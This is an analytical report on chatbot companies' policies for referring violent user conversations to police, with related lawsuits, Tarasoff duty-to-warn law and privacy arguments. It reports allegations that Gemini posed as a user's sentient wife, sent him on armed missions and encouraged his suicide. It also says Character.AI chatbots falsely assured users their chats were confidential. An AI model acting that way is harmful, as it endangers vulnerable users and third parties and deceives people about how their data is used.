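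OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, explained the looser rule to users. The company now notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The notice repeated almost word for word what O'Leary had told the minister about target, means and timing, so that part publicised a change OpenAI had already made.

OpenAI's wording has also changed in less obvious ways since August 2025. It now says "notify" instead of "may refer", which is a firmer commitment, although OpenAI still decides whether a case meets the test. Reviewers now look for a "risk" instead of a "threat" or, in O'Leary's account of the June 2025 decision, "planning". They can point to a threat or a plan in a chat, but to judge risk they must estimate what the user might do next. The key sentence also no longer includes the words "serious physical",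 though the surrounding text makes clear that OpenAI means violence.

The rule still requires imminence, but it no longer requires the user to have said when the attack will happen. Suppose someone writes about hating a school and asks where to buy ammunition, but mentions no date. Under the June 2025 test, reviewers could have closed the case because there was no imminent plan. Under the April rule, they have to use other signs to judge how close the danger is. OpenAI says its staff assess the most serious cases with "structured criteria", but Cheon and colleagues point out that the company's documents do not describe those criteria.

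The April notice explains the steps that lead to a referral. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, search users' content and behaviour for warning signs. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for a more detailed investigation, or act on a breach of the rules. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A user can appeal against a ban, but the notice offers no way to contest a referral.

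In April, OpenAI did not repeat its 2025 statement about self-harm. Cheon and colleagues treat the statement as still in force because nothing has replaced it. Because it uses the word "currently", the statement describes what OpenAI does more than it promises what OpenAI will do.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reported on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every four million people, based on the older figure of 800 million weekly users.

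According to Rijo, OpenAI did not disclose which countries and agencies received the reports, how many reports led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company also did not say how many conversations its systems flagged or its staff reviewed. The count shows that referrals are rare among users as a whole, but nobody outside the company can tell how often reviewers call the police after reading a worrying chat, or how often they are right.

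OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's voluntary reports in one quarter were therefore more than seven times the number of emergency requests in the previous two quarters. The periods differ, and a request is not quite equivalent to a referral, but the gap is large enough to suggest that in emergencies OpenAI now contacts the police far more often than they contact it. Both the voluntary reports and the emergency requests are far fewer than the 126,597 reports about child exploitation that OpenAI sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the same half-year, under a law that gives it much less choice.

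OpenAI also said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, on condition that he wear an electronic tag and not approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

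Those dates put the arrest at around 20 June. If they are right, OpenAI made the referral before the third quarter began, so the case is not one of the 200 it illustrates. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and cyberstalking does not always involve a plan to hurt anyone. Neither case shows that an attack would have happened without the referral, though that would be hard to show in any single case.

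The Brazilian lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police could not see whether the chatbot had discouraged or encouraged the man, and his own words were harder to interpret. Leaving out the replies can protect the company as well as the user's privacy.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. But OpenAI has not committed to reporting any particular statistic, such as the number of referrals by country, and it will choose which findings are meaningful enough to share.

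In October, OpenAI also announced more ways to respond without involving the police. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Neither Constantin nor Rijo reports any change to the threshold for calling the police.

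### Six companies side by side

Cheon and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what companies publish about these referrals. Between 9 and 12 October 2026 they collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and material on government requests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They analysed 27 documents.

Three of the authors evaluated each company on eight points, including how serious and imminent the harm must be, who decides, and what the user learns before and after a referral. All three agreed on 40 of the 48 judgements (83 per cent) in the first round, and on 41 (85 per cent) after reconsidering seven of them. Every split was two to one, and the majority reading stood.

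In the final round, all three agreed on imminence, on who decides and on notice after a referral. They disagreed most about how far companies limit the data they hand over. All three used the same guidelines and the same selection of key passages, so the 85 per cent figure measures how consistently they applied a method, not whether a court or an ordinary user would read the documents the same way.

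The table follows their final readings.

| Company | Type of harm | Must it be imminent? | Who decides | Recipient | Data passed on | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned violence against others | Yes | Trained staff review the case | Law enforcement, for risks to others only | Personal data, including use of the service; no stated limit | Criteria and procedure in advance; nothing promised afterwards |
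| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No | Not stated; requires a good-faith belief, or is at the company's sole discretion | Government, law enforcement and others | Prompts, replies and actions, among other things | Situations in advance; nothing promised afterwards |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No | Not stated; requires a good-faith belief | Not stated | "Personal information" | Purpose only; nothing promised afterwards |
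| Microsoft | Death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Only for some grounds | Not stated; requires a belief | Law enforcement | "Limited information", which may include content | Situations in advance; nothing promised afterwards |
| Meta | Danger to life, but also fraud and harm to rights or property | Only as one example | Not stated; requires a good-faith belief | Law enforcement, government, affiliates and others | "Information" | Situations in advance, and that detection can lead to contact with police; nothing promised afterwards |
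| xAI | Harm to personal safety, rights or property | No | Not stated | "Others" | Prompts and replies | Purpose only; nothing promised afterwards |

On this reading, OpenAI is the only company that limits referrals to violence, requires imminence and tells users that people review a case first. Anthropic, which made the referrals in San Francisco, Florida and Namyangju, could also report a serious threat to a building under its policy. None of the six companies requires the threatened person or place to be identifiable.

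Some of these readings depend on how a policy's scope is interpreted. Anthropic's help pages mention emergencies that could cause "imminent physical harm or death", but in a policy about government requests, so Cheon and colleagues left that sentence out. If it also covers reports the company makes without a request, Anthropic does name imminent danger to life as one ground for a referral. Microsoft's row may overstate its commitments for its chatbot, Copilot. The more specific ones come from a company-wide question-and-answer page, and nothing in the documents confirms that the page applies to Copilot. xAI's policy covers the Grok app and website, while X's own policies cover Grok when people use it inside that social network.

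Little seems to have changed in these documents since the study. xAI updated its privacy policy on 11 October but left the relevant parts unchanged. Anthropic's new usage policy, due to take effect on 12 November, set no conditions for reporting users to outside authorities.

### Which document counts

OpenAI's good showing depends on which of its documents takes priority. In April it told users that it reports imminent and credible risks to others. But its US privacy policy, updated on 10 September, lets it share personal data with government authorities to protect its "rights or property", or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Someone who tells ChatGPT about stealing from an employer would conclude from the April notice that OpenAI won't report them, and from the privacy policy that it might.

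Neither OpenAI nor any of the other companies has said which document prevails. Cheon and colleagues regard this as their most important finding. They let the specific notice override the general policy, and they acknowledge that this was their own decision.

The findings depend on how the evaluators interpret broad sharing clauses. In the first round, they assumed that a company with such a clause meant to keep the freedom it gave, and all three judged that OpenAI had not limited its referrals to danger to life, to imminent harm or to risks to other people. After the team changed the rule of interpretation, the same three people reviewed the same texts and all judged that it had. If general clauses prevail, no company limits referrals to imminent danger or to threats to life, and Microsoft's statement that it passes on only limited information no longer counts.

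There are reasonable arguments for both readings. Lawyers often let a specific provision override a general one, and the April notice deals directly with when OpenAI calls the police, while the privacy policy covers data sharing in general. But the privacy policy is newer, and OpenAI could easily have added an exception for private conversations when updating it. The April notice also leaves room for other reports, because OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk, not that it does so *only* then.

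If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, these broad clauses do not allow a company to disclose conversations that the Act protects, unless accepting the terms of service counts as consent to the disclosure. In either case, a user cannot learn the legal limit from the company's policy.

On either reading, OpenAI still describes human review and the steps from a flag to a referral, and says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. None of the companies says which facts would lead it to make a report, such as the purchase of a weapon or a visit to a possible target. None promises to tell users when it has reported them.

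That silence is odd, because five of the six companies say they generally notify users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta also promise to notify users once an emergency has passed. A user may therefore be told about a police request for their data, but not learn that the company reported them on its own initiative until officers arrive. In Canada, a company that relies on the emergency exception could break the law if it doesn't notify the user in writing.

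None of the documents in the study mention different criteria for different countries. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots, companies would have to report some European users on suspicion alone, and OpenAI's April notice would understate what the company has to report in Europe.

OpenAI has published more precise details about its self-harm alerts than about what it sends to the police or how quickly. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adult users choose someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI says that a trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, that it tries to finish the review in under an hour, and that the contact sees no chat details.

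### What the documents cannot show

Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to fill these gaps. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), Aaronson and Moreno put the same five questions about users' rights and welfare to older and newer models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Asked whether OpenAI trains its models on conversations, GPT-4o said it does so only if users opt in, while GPT-5 said it may do so unless they opt out. Aaronson and Moreno caution that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about their own systems. None of their questions concerned threats against other people, but a model that misstates its developer's training policy could also misstate the developer's policy on reporting threats.

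A search of the four companies' websites found nobody at staff, management or board level who was accountable for responsible AI. Accountability for referrals is also unclear. OpenAI's notices describe trained reviewers and outside experts, but not who makes the final decision when people inside the company disagree, as they reportedly did over Van Rootselaar's account.

Companies may also act better or worse than their published policies. In the Florida case, an Anthropic team read the messages before reporting them, though the company's documents do not promise human review. In San Francisco, Anthropic cited an internal policy when it withheld the user's messages from the police, though its public terms reserve the right to hand over prompts and replies. The company seems to follow some rules stricter than its published ones, but users cannot read those rules or hold the company to them.

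O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had a system for spotting people who open a new account after a ban for violent activity. The system missed Van Rootselaar's second account.

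## The case for a legal duty to report

OpenAI can rewrite its referral rule at any time, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, therefore wants lawmakers to require reports from chatbot companies. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims and the province of British Columbia have gone to court instead. They argue that OpenAI already had a duty to act on what it knew in June 2025 and broke it by not calling the police.

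### Why supporters would not leave the choice to the company

Someone planning an attack may tell a chatbot things they hide from everyone they know. The company may then be the only one able to warn anybody, and a warning takes little more than a phone call. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, opposes a legal duty but accepts part of this argument. He said in the article that The Star reprinted that a company aware of such content has an obligation to act, "maybe not a legal one, but an ethical one".

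Supporters of a legal duty doubt that companies will reliably meet that obligation, because silence is often in their interest. As Marple pointed out, a referral can expose what the chatbot contributed. A company that reports a harmless customer also risks a complaint and some bad press, whereas if it stays silent about a dangerous one, strangers get hurt and the public may never learn that there was a warning.

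*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a web page by the law firm Edelson, asks whether OpenAI's policy considered the risk of not reporting or only the risk of over-reporting. The page invites potential clients to get in touch, and the firm makes money from such cases, but the question is fair. One reason OpenAI gave for caution, the distress of a police visit, is a harm of over-reporting.

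Police can also find out things that a company can't. They can look up earlier calls to an address, check whether someone owns a gun and talk to the family. If police judge which threats are credible, as Marple wants, a company that makes a report is only asking someone better informed to take a look, so the threshold for reporting can be fairly low. The report would have to include the user's own words, which Anthropic's report in San Francisco did not.

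In its lawsuit, British Columbia says that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The complaint names Sam Altman among those who overruled the safety team and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, a legal duty might have changed the outcome, because the employees who wanted to call the police could have told their superiors that the law required it.

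OpenAI's recent behaviour somewhat weakens the case for a legal duty. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 although no general law on violent threats required them, so commercial pressure no longer only discourages reporting. But OpenAI made those referrals after eight deaths and a series of lawsuits. A company that has never been in the news is under much less of that pressure, whereas a statute would apply to it and OpenAI alike.

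### What 21 prosecutors asked for

Twenty-one American prosecutors from the coalition Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies on 3 December 2026 about chatbots and gun violence. They include the district attorney of every New York City borough and the chief prosecutors of Seattle and Denver. In their letters, they call the use of chatbots to facilitate shootings a "growing threat", according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

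The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could help someone commit gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. Under their proposal, each company would also publish its firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them.

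None of this creates a statutory duty, since a company that ignores the letter breaks no law. A company could also do what the prosecutors ask by contacting a crisis team without telling the police. To create a duty, a legislature would have to define a serious threat and set a reporting deadline, and it would presumably want to cover bombs and knives as well as guns.

The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert law enforcement about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI said in its April notice that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks. But OpenAI wrote that policy and decides when it applies, which is probably what the prosecutors object to.

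### Tarasoff v. Regents

American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. A bystander who overhears a threat on a train doesn't have to do anything about it. The main exception covers people who have a *special relationship* with the dangerous person or with the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court applied that exception to psychotherapists. The ruling created a *duty to warn or protect*, which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a third party whom a patient threatens.

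Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts the Tarasoff case and proposes extending it to AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined and notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. Her parents sued the clinicians and the police for failing to warn the family or confine him.

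The court first announced a duty to warn, then reheard the case and replaced that duty with a broader duty to protect. Under the broader duty, a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person must use reasonable care to protect that person. The court ruled only on whether the parents could sue. It did not decide whether the therapists had been careless, and the parties later settled.

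In the same decision, the court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. The police knew about Poddar's threat and had briefly detained him, but knowing about the danger was not enough to create a duty. This is a problem for the argument that an AI company must act simply because of what it has read.

In 1985, California's legislature wrote a narrower version of the rule into law. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and law enforcement. A 2013 amendment renamed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect".

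By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty on therapists, 17 let therapists disclose a threat without requiring it, and four recognise no duty at all. So 21 states have declined to make therapists act, even though therapists have professional training and know their patients.

### Whether Tarasoff fits an AI company

A company's relationship with a user is in some ways closer than a therapist's with a patient. Some people talk to a chatbot every day, and the company stores the conversations and can change the replies or close the account. But the company provides a service to hundreds of millions of people and has not agreed to treat any of them. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a social website owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he had met there. The court stressed that the site treated all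 users' content neutrally. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to neutrality because its own model generates half of the conversation.

Lior thinks a duty may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a strict professional duty of confidentiality, while software companies have much weaker confidentiality obligations. But this argument partly undermines itself, because the therapist's duty to protect came out of a close relationship with the patient. If AI companies owe their users little confidentiality because the relationship is loose, a court may find it too loose to support a duty to protect anyone else.

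It is also hard to say what a company should have known. Courts can judge a therapist against the standards of the profession, but the staff who review flagged chats have no comparable standards. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to show that they can predict violence. She regards Tumbler Ridge as a fairly straightforward case because OpenAI's classifiers flagged the content and people reviewed it. But knowing that reviewers saw the messages doesn't settle what they should have concluded, and OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed about them.

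The requirement of an identifiable victim would exclude many of the worst cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not named one. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened a particular victim. If Van Rootselaar had not named the school or anyone in it by June 2025, the families would face the same obstacle. Some other courts have been less strict. In *Lipari v. Sears* (1980), a federal court in Nebraska allowed a claim over a psychiatric patient who had fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub, although nobody could have named the victims in advance.

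As for reasonable steps, the clinicians in *Tarasoff* called the police, who let Poddar go. California's statute therefore calls for therapists to contact the victim as well. An AI company might not be able to lawfully contact the victim, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure only to governmental entities. If the Act applies to chatbots, a state that extended its rule for therapists to AI companies would be requiring something that federal law forbids. In practice, a company's duty would have to be mainly to tell the authorities. Lior also considers restricting a user's account or alerting an emergency contact, but she warns that intrusive measures could greatly reduce people's liberty, given how many violent conversations are harmless.

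### The lawsuits

Families of people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. The families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of giving the attacker a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public (2026). One suit comes from the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived three gunshot wounds to the head and neck. It replaces one they filed in Canada in March, Futurism reports.

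Teachers, students and a principal also sued OpenAI on 2 September, alleging that it had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages to help pay for the recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could work like a reporting rule, but it would bind only OpenAI.

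The families don't depend entirely on a duty to report. If ChatGPT was a defective product, they can seek compensation for the harm it caused without showing that OpenAI had a special relationship with anybody. They also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attack, which will be harder to prove because it normally requires knowing and substantial help. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), the Gebala suit describes OpenAI's June 2025 ban as a one-off deactivation that users could easily get around by following the company's own published guidance. If so, OpenAI will struggle to present the ban as a reasonable precaution.

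In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It said that the witnesses and records are there, and that the shooting raises questions about British Columbian law, including policing, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. A move could make a large difference to the families, because *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian judges.

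凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued, in a less heavily redacted filing that became public on 7 December, that no law required it to tell the police about the attacker's conversations. The company denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient clearly threatens a specific target. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

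Those numbers help OpenAI rebut the claim that ChatGPT was a willing accomplice, but they may weaken its position on the duty to report. In each refusal, OpenAI's own software treated a request as unacceptable, and the families can ask why so many refusals did not prompt a human review. OpenAI can answer that chatbots refuse many harmless requests and that a refusal, unlike a flag, does not alert staff.

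According to the same filing, the attacker complained about a new version of ChatGPT in autumn 2025, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90 per cent. OpenAI had banned her first account in June, so she was presumably using her second.

OpenAI had tried to keep the quoted chats sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. In early December, Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that most of the material could become public. She noted that neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor other British Columbian authorities had asked for secrecy. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said when she announced the lawsuit that OpenAI had refused to share the chats with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

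In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, it is less clear that any employee knew about the danger. Joel Gavalas is suing over the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, who killed himself in October 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, posed as Jonathan's sentient wife, sent him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport, with plans for a "mass-casualty event", and then encouraged his suicide. The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times. Lior adds that the flags came over five weeks and that Google never restricted the account.

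That is more than one flag a day, but it does not show that a person read any of them. If nobody did, a duty that begins only when a person knows of the danger would not have applied, and the case would depend on whether Google should have read them. The formal claims are negligence and defective design, so the court could decide them without ruling on a duty to call the police. Google denies that it designed Gemini to encourage violence or self-harm, and says the chatbot identified itself as AI and referred him to crisis hotlines several times.

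OpenAI has a simpler defence in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company. The dispute seems to concern ChatGPT's responses to the gunman rather than OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

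No reported ruling in these cases has decided whether an AI company has a duty to warn. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit proceed over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself, but he was deciding whether the case should wait for parallel proceedings in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

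### Reporting the way banks do

Marple wants chatbot companies to file *suspicious-activity reports*, as American banks must when a transaction may be linked to a crime. His proposal would not depend on how judges read *Tarasoff*. Under a Treasury rule dating from 1996, a bank must file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a problem, such as money that comes from a crime or a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose.

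The bank sends its report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, which keeps it in a database that investigators can search. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and in urgent cases it must call law enforcement immediately. It is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. In return, federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report.

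A similar law for chatbots would avoid several problems with *Tarasoff*. Families would not have to show that the company had a special relationship with the user, and the user would not need to have named a victim. Reviewers would need only a reason for suspicion, which investigators would then evaluate.

The banking system also shows how a duty to report can lead to too many reports. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. A bank rarely gets into trouble for filing too many, but it can face a very large fine for missing a money launderer, so staff file reports to protect the bank. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, institutions that kept track said law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 per cent of their reports. That figure may understate how useful the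 reports are, because banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, Mike German, the former FBI agent quoted in The Star, worries that more reports about chatbot conversations might overwhelm the police.

Companies can also file a report instead of doing anything else. In 2020, journalists used more than 2,000 leaked reports to show that banks had kept moving money for customers they had already reported. An AI company could likewise file a report and take no further action.

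This model suits violence less well than money laundering. A report about a bank transfer can still be useful months later, when someone investigates the account holder, but a report about a planned shooting is of little use unless somebody acts on it quickly, which often means sending officers to a person's home. A low threshold for reporting therefore does more harm to innocent people when the subject is violence. There is also no obvious equivalent of the $5,000 minimum to keep out trivial cases.

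### Whether a duty would make companies agents of the state

Zadig objects to Marple's proposal on constitutional grounds. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches binds the government, not private companies, but if a company searches on the government's behalf, courts can treat it as the government's agent and apply the same limits. Zadig fears that a reporting law would make companies government agents and turn the investigations they do now into unconstitutional searches. A judge could then exclude the chats from a trial, which would help some violent people avoid conviction.

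*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how this can happen. AOL's automated filter recognised one of four images attached to an email as known child sexual abuse material. Without opening the email, AOL forwarded it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that the center was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search that went beyond AOL's. The defendant's conviction was still upheld, because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

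*Ackerman* concerned the organisation that received the report and did not hold that AOL was an agent of the state. Other appeals courts, in *United States v. Richardson* (2010), *United States v. Cameron* (2012) and *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), held that AOL and Yahoo were not agents of the state when they searched for abuse material, even though the law required them to report what they found. The companies had their own reasons to search, and the law did not require them to. A duty limited to threats that a company has already found would probably survive in court for the same reason.

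A private company's search can still count as a government search even if the government didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that let railways test their crews for drugs and alcohol. The Court treated even the tests that were optional for the railways as government searches, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that endorsed monitoring, protected companies that did it and required them to hand over the results might look similar.

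The banking model does not resolve the privacy concern. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records, so compulsory reporting by banks is much easier to defend. Courts have not settled whether the same is true of chatbot histories, and a private conversation reveals much more about someone than a deposit slip does.

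Supporters of a duty also reply that reporting is meant to prevent violence. If a court excludes a chat from a trial, its author becomes harder to convict, but by then police may already have used the report to stop a school shooting.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the appeals court that covers California ruled that police needed a warrant to open image files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. This ruling and *Ackerman* suggest that companies can reduce the risk by having staff read messages first and sending the police only the messages they have read.

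### Whether a duty would reward not looking

If a duty begins only when a company knows about a threat, the company can avoid the duty by limiting what it learns. It could scan fewer conversations, set its classifiers to flag only the most extreme ones, or encrypt chats so that its own staff cannot read them. Lior acknowledges that an overbroad duty might lead companies to stop monitoring, but argues that courts would probably reject wilful blindness, given the clear evidence that serious harm can occur.

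That may be too optimistic. Wilful blindness usually means strongly suspecting a particular fact and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that never scans for violence may not suspect any particular user. It could also say, perhaps sincerely, that it chose not to scan in order to protect privacy.

The law on child sexual abuse material provides some evidence of how companies respond to a duty to report. Providers must report what they find but need not look for it, and the number of reports varies enormously. In 2023 Google made about 1.5 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, while Apple made 267. Apple's figure shows that a very large company can look for little and still comply with such a law, though Apple has long presented privacy as a selling point and may not have been trying to avoid a duty to report. Google's figure, like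 OpenAI's large number of reports in 2026, shows that a reporting duty doesn't stop every company from looking.

AI companies also have their own reasons to keep looking for dangerous users. They want to catch fraud and hacking, and Anthropic has found threats against its own staff. A company that switched off its monitoring to escape a reporting duty would lose some of that protection and struggle to explain the decision after an attack.

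A legislature could remove companies' incentive to stay ignorant by making them liable for threats they *should* have found, much as *Tarasoff* covered dangers that a therapist should have recognised. But companies can only find threats by searching, so such a rule would come close to ordering a search and would raise the Fourth Amendment problem again. A duty based on actual knowledge is safer constitutionally, but companies can more easily avoid it.

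## The case for privacy with a narrow emergency exception

Any duty to report gives a company a reason either to avoid reviewing conversations or to search everyone's. People who put privacy first object to the searching and would let companies call the police only in a narrow class of emergencies.

Their argument starts from how much people confide in chatbots. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* observes that people tell chatbots what they once told a doctor, a lawyer or a diary, and that the interfaces invite them to. The law treats these conversations as ordinary business records. Some chatbots even tell users that their chats are confidential. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a US Justice Department filing in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Users who ask whether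 their chats are private get the reply that the chatbot is a "safe, confidential space", but the company's privacy policy suggests that it can sell at least some of those chats.

### Private writing, and what a wrong report does

Someone who writes in a paper diary that he wants to kill his boss, and does nothing more, has committed no crime. Criminal law generally punishes acts, and even attempted murder requires a real step towards the killing. Far more people imagine violence than commit it, and writing down an angry thought can help get rid of it.

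*United States v. Valle* (2015) concerned a New York police officer who had written online about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge acquitted him, and a federal appeals court upheld the acquittal because prosecutors had not proved that the chats were more than fantasy. By then he had spent well over a year in custody. But his wife had found the chats and gone to the FBI, and few people would say she should have kept quiet. The case therefore supports limits on punishing people for what they write more clearly than limits on reporting it to the police.

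A warning can itself do a lot of damage. On 3 April 2026, according to Particle News, the French police tactical unit RAID arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI had alerted the French authorities. Police searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was taken from custody to a hospital against his will. He may well have needed care, so the alert was not simply a mistake, but he got that care through an arrest by an armed police unit.

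The harm to people whom the police never visit is less visible. To find a few dangerous conversations, a company's software has to examine everyone's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, compares a chat log to a handwritten diary and gives examples of prompts that people would not want the state to read, such as "how to escape an abusive relationship". EFF is writing about government demands for data, and argues that the police should get a warrant. When a company refers a conversation to the police on its own initiative, no officer has to persuade a judge to allow a search, because the company has already done it. EFF does not extend its argument to these referrals, but a supporter of privacy easily could. Most of the evidence on how much people hold back when they think someone is watching comes from other kinds of surveillance.

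Civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me". She also said it was not easy to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that helps them carry out mass killings. The interview appears in Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026).

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, is less ambivalent. Its vice president, Luke Neilson, attacks Canada's pending digital safety legislation, Bill C-34, in an opinion piece for the Epoch Times. The bill would make chatbot services immediately interrupt a conversation in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Neilson argues that a service can't find those conversations without scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones. He also expects companies facing fines of up to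 3 per cent of global revenue to send wrongly flagged conversations to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain them.

He is right about the monitoring, although the large companies already do it. His prediction about the police is more speculative because the bill, as he describes it, makes a company tell a regulator its criteria for escalating chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "if any exist", and this does not require the company to report anyone.

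### Altman's call for confidentiality

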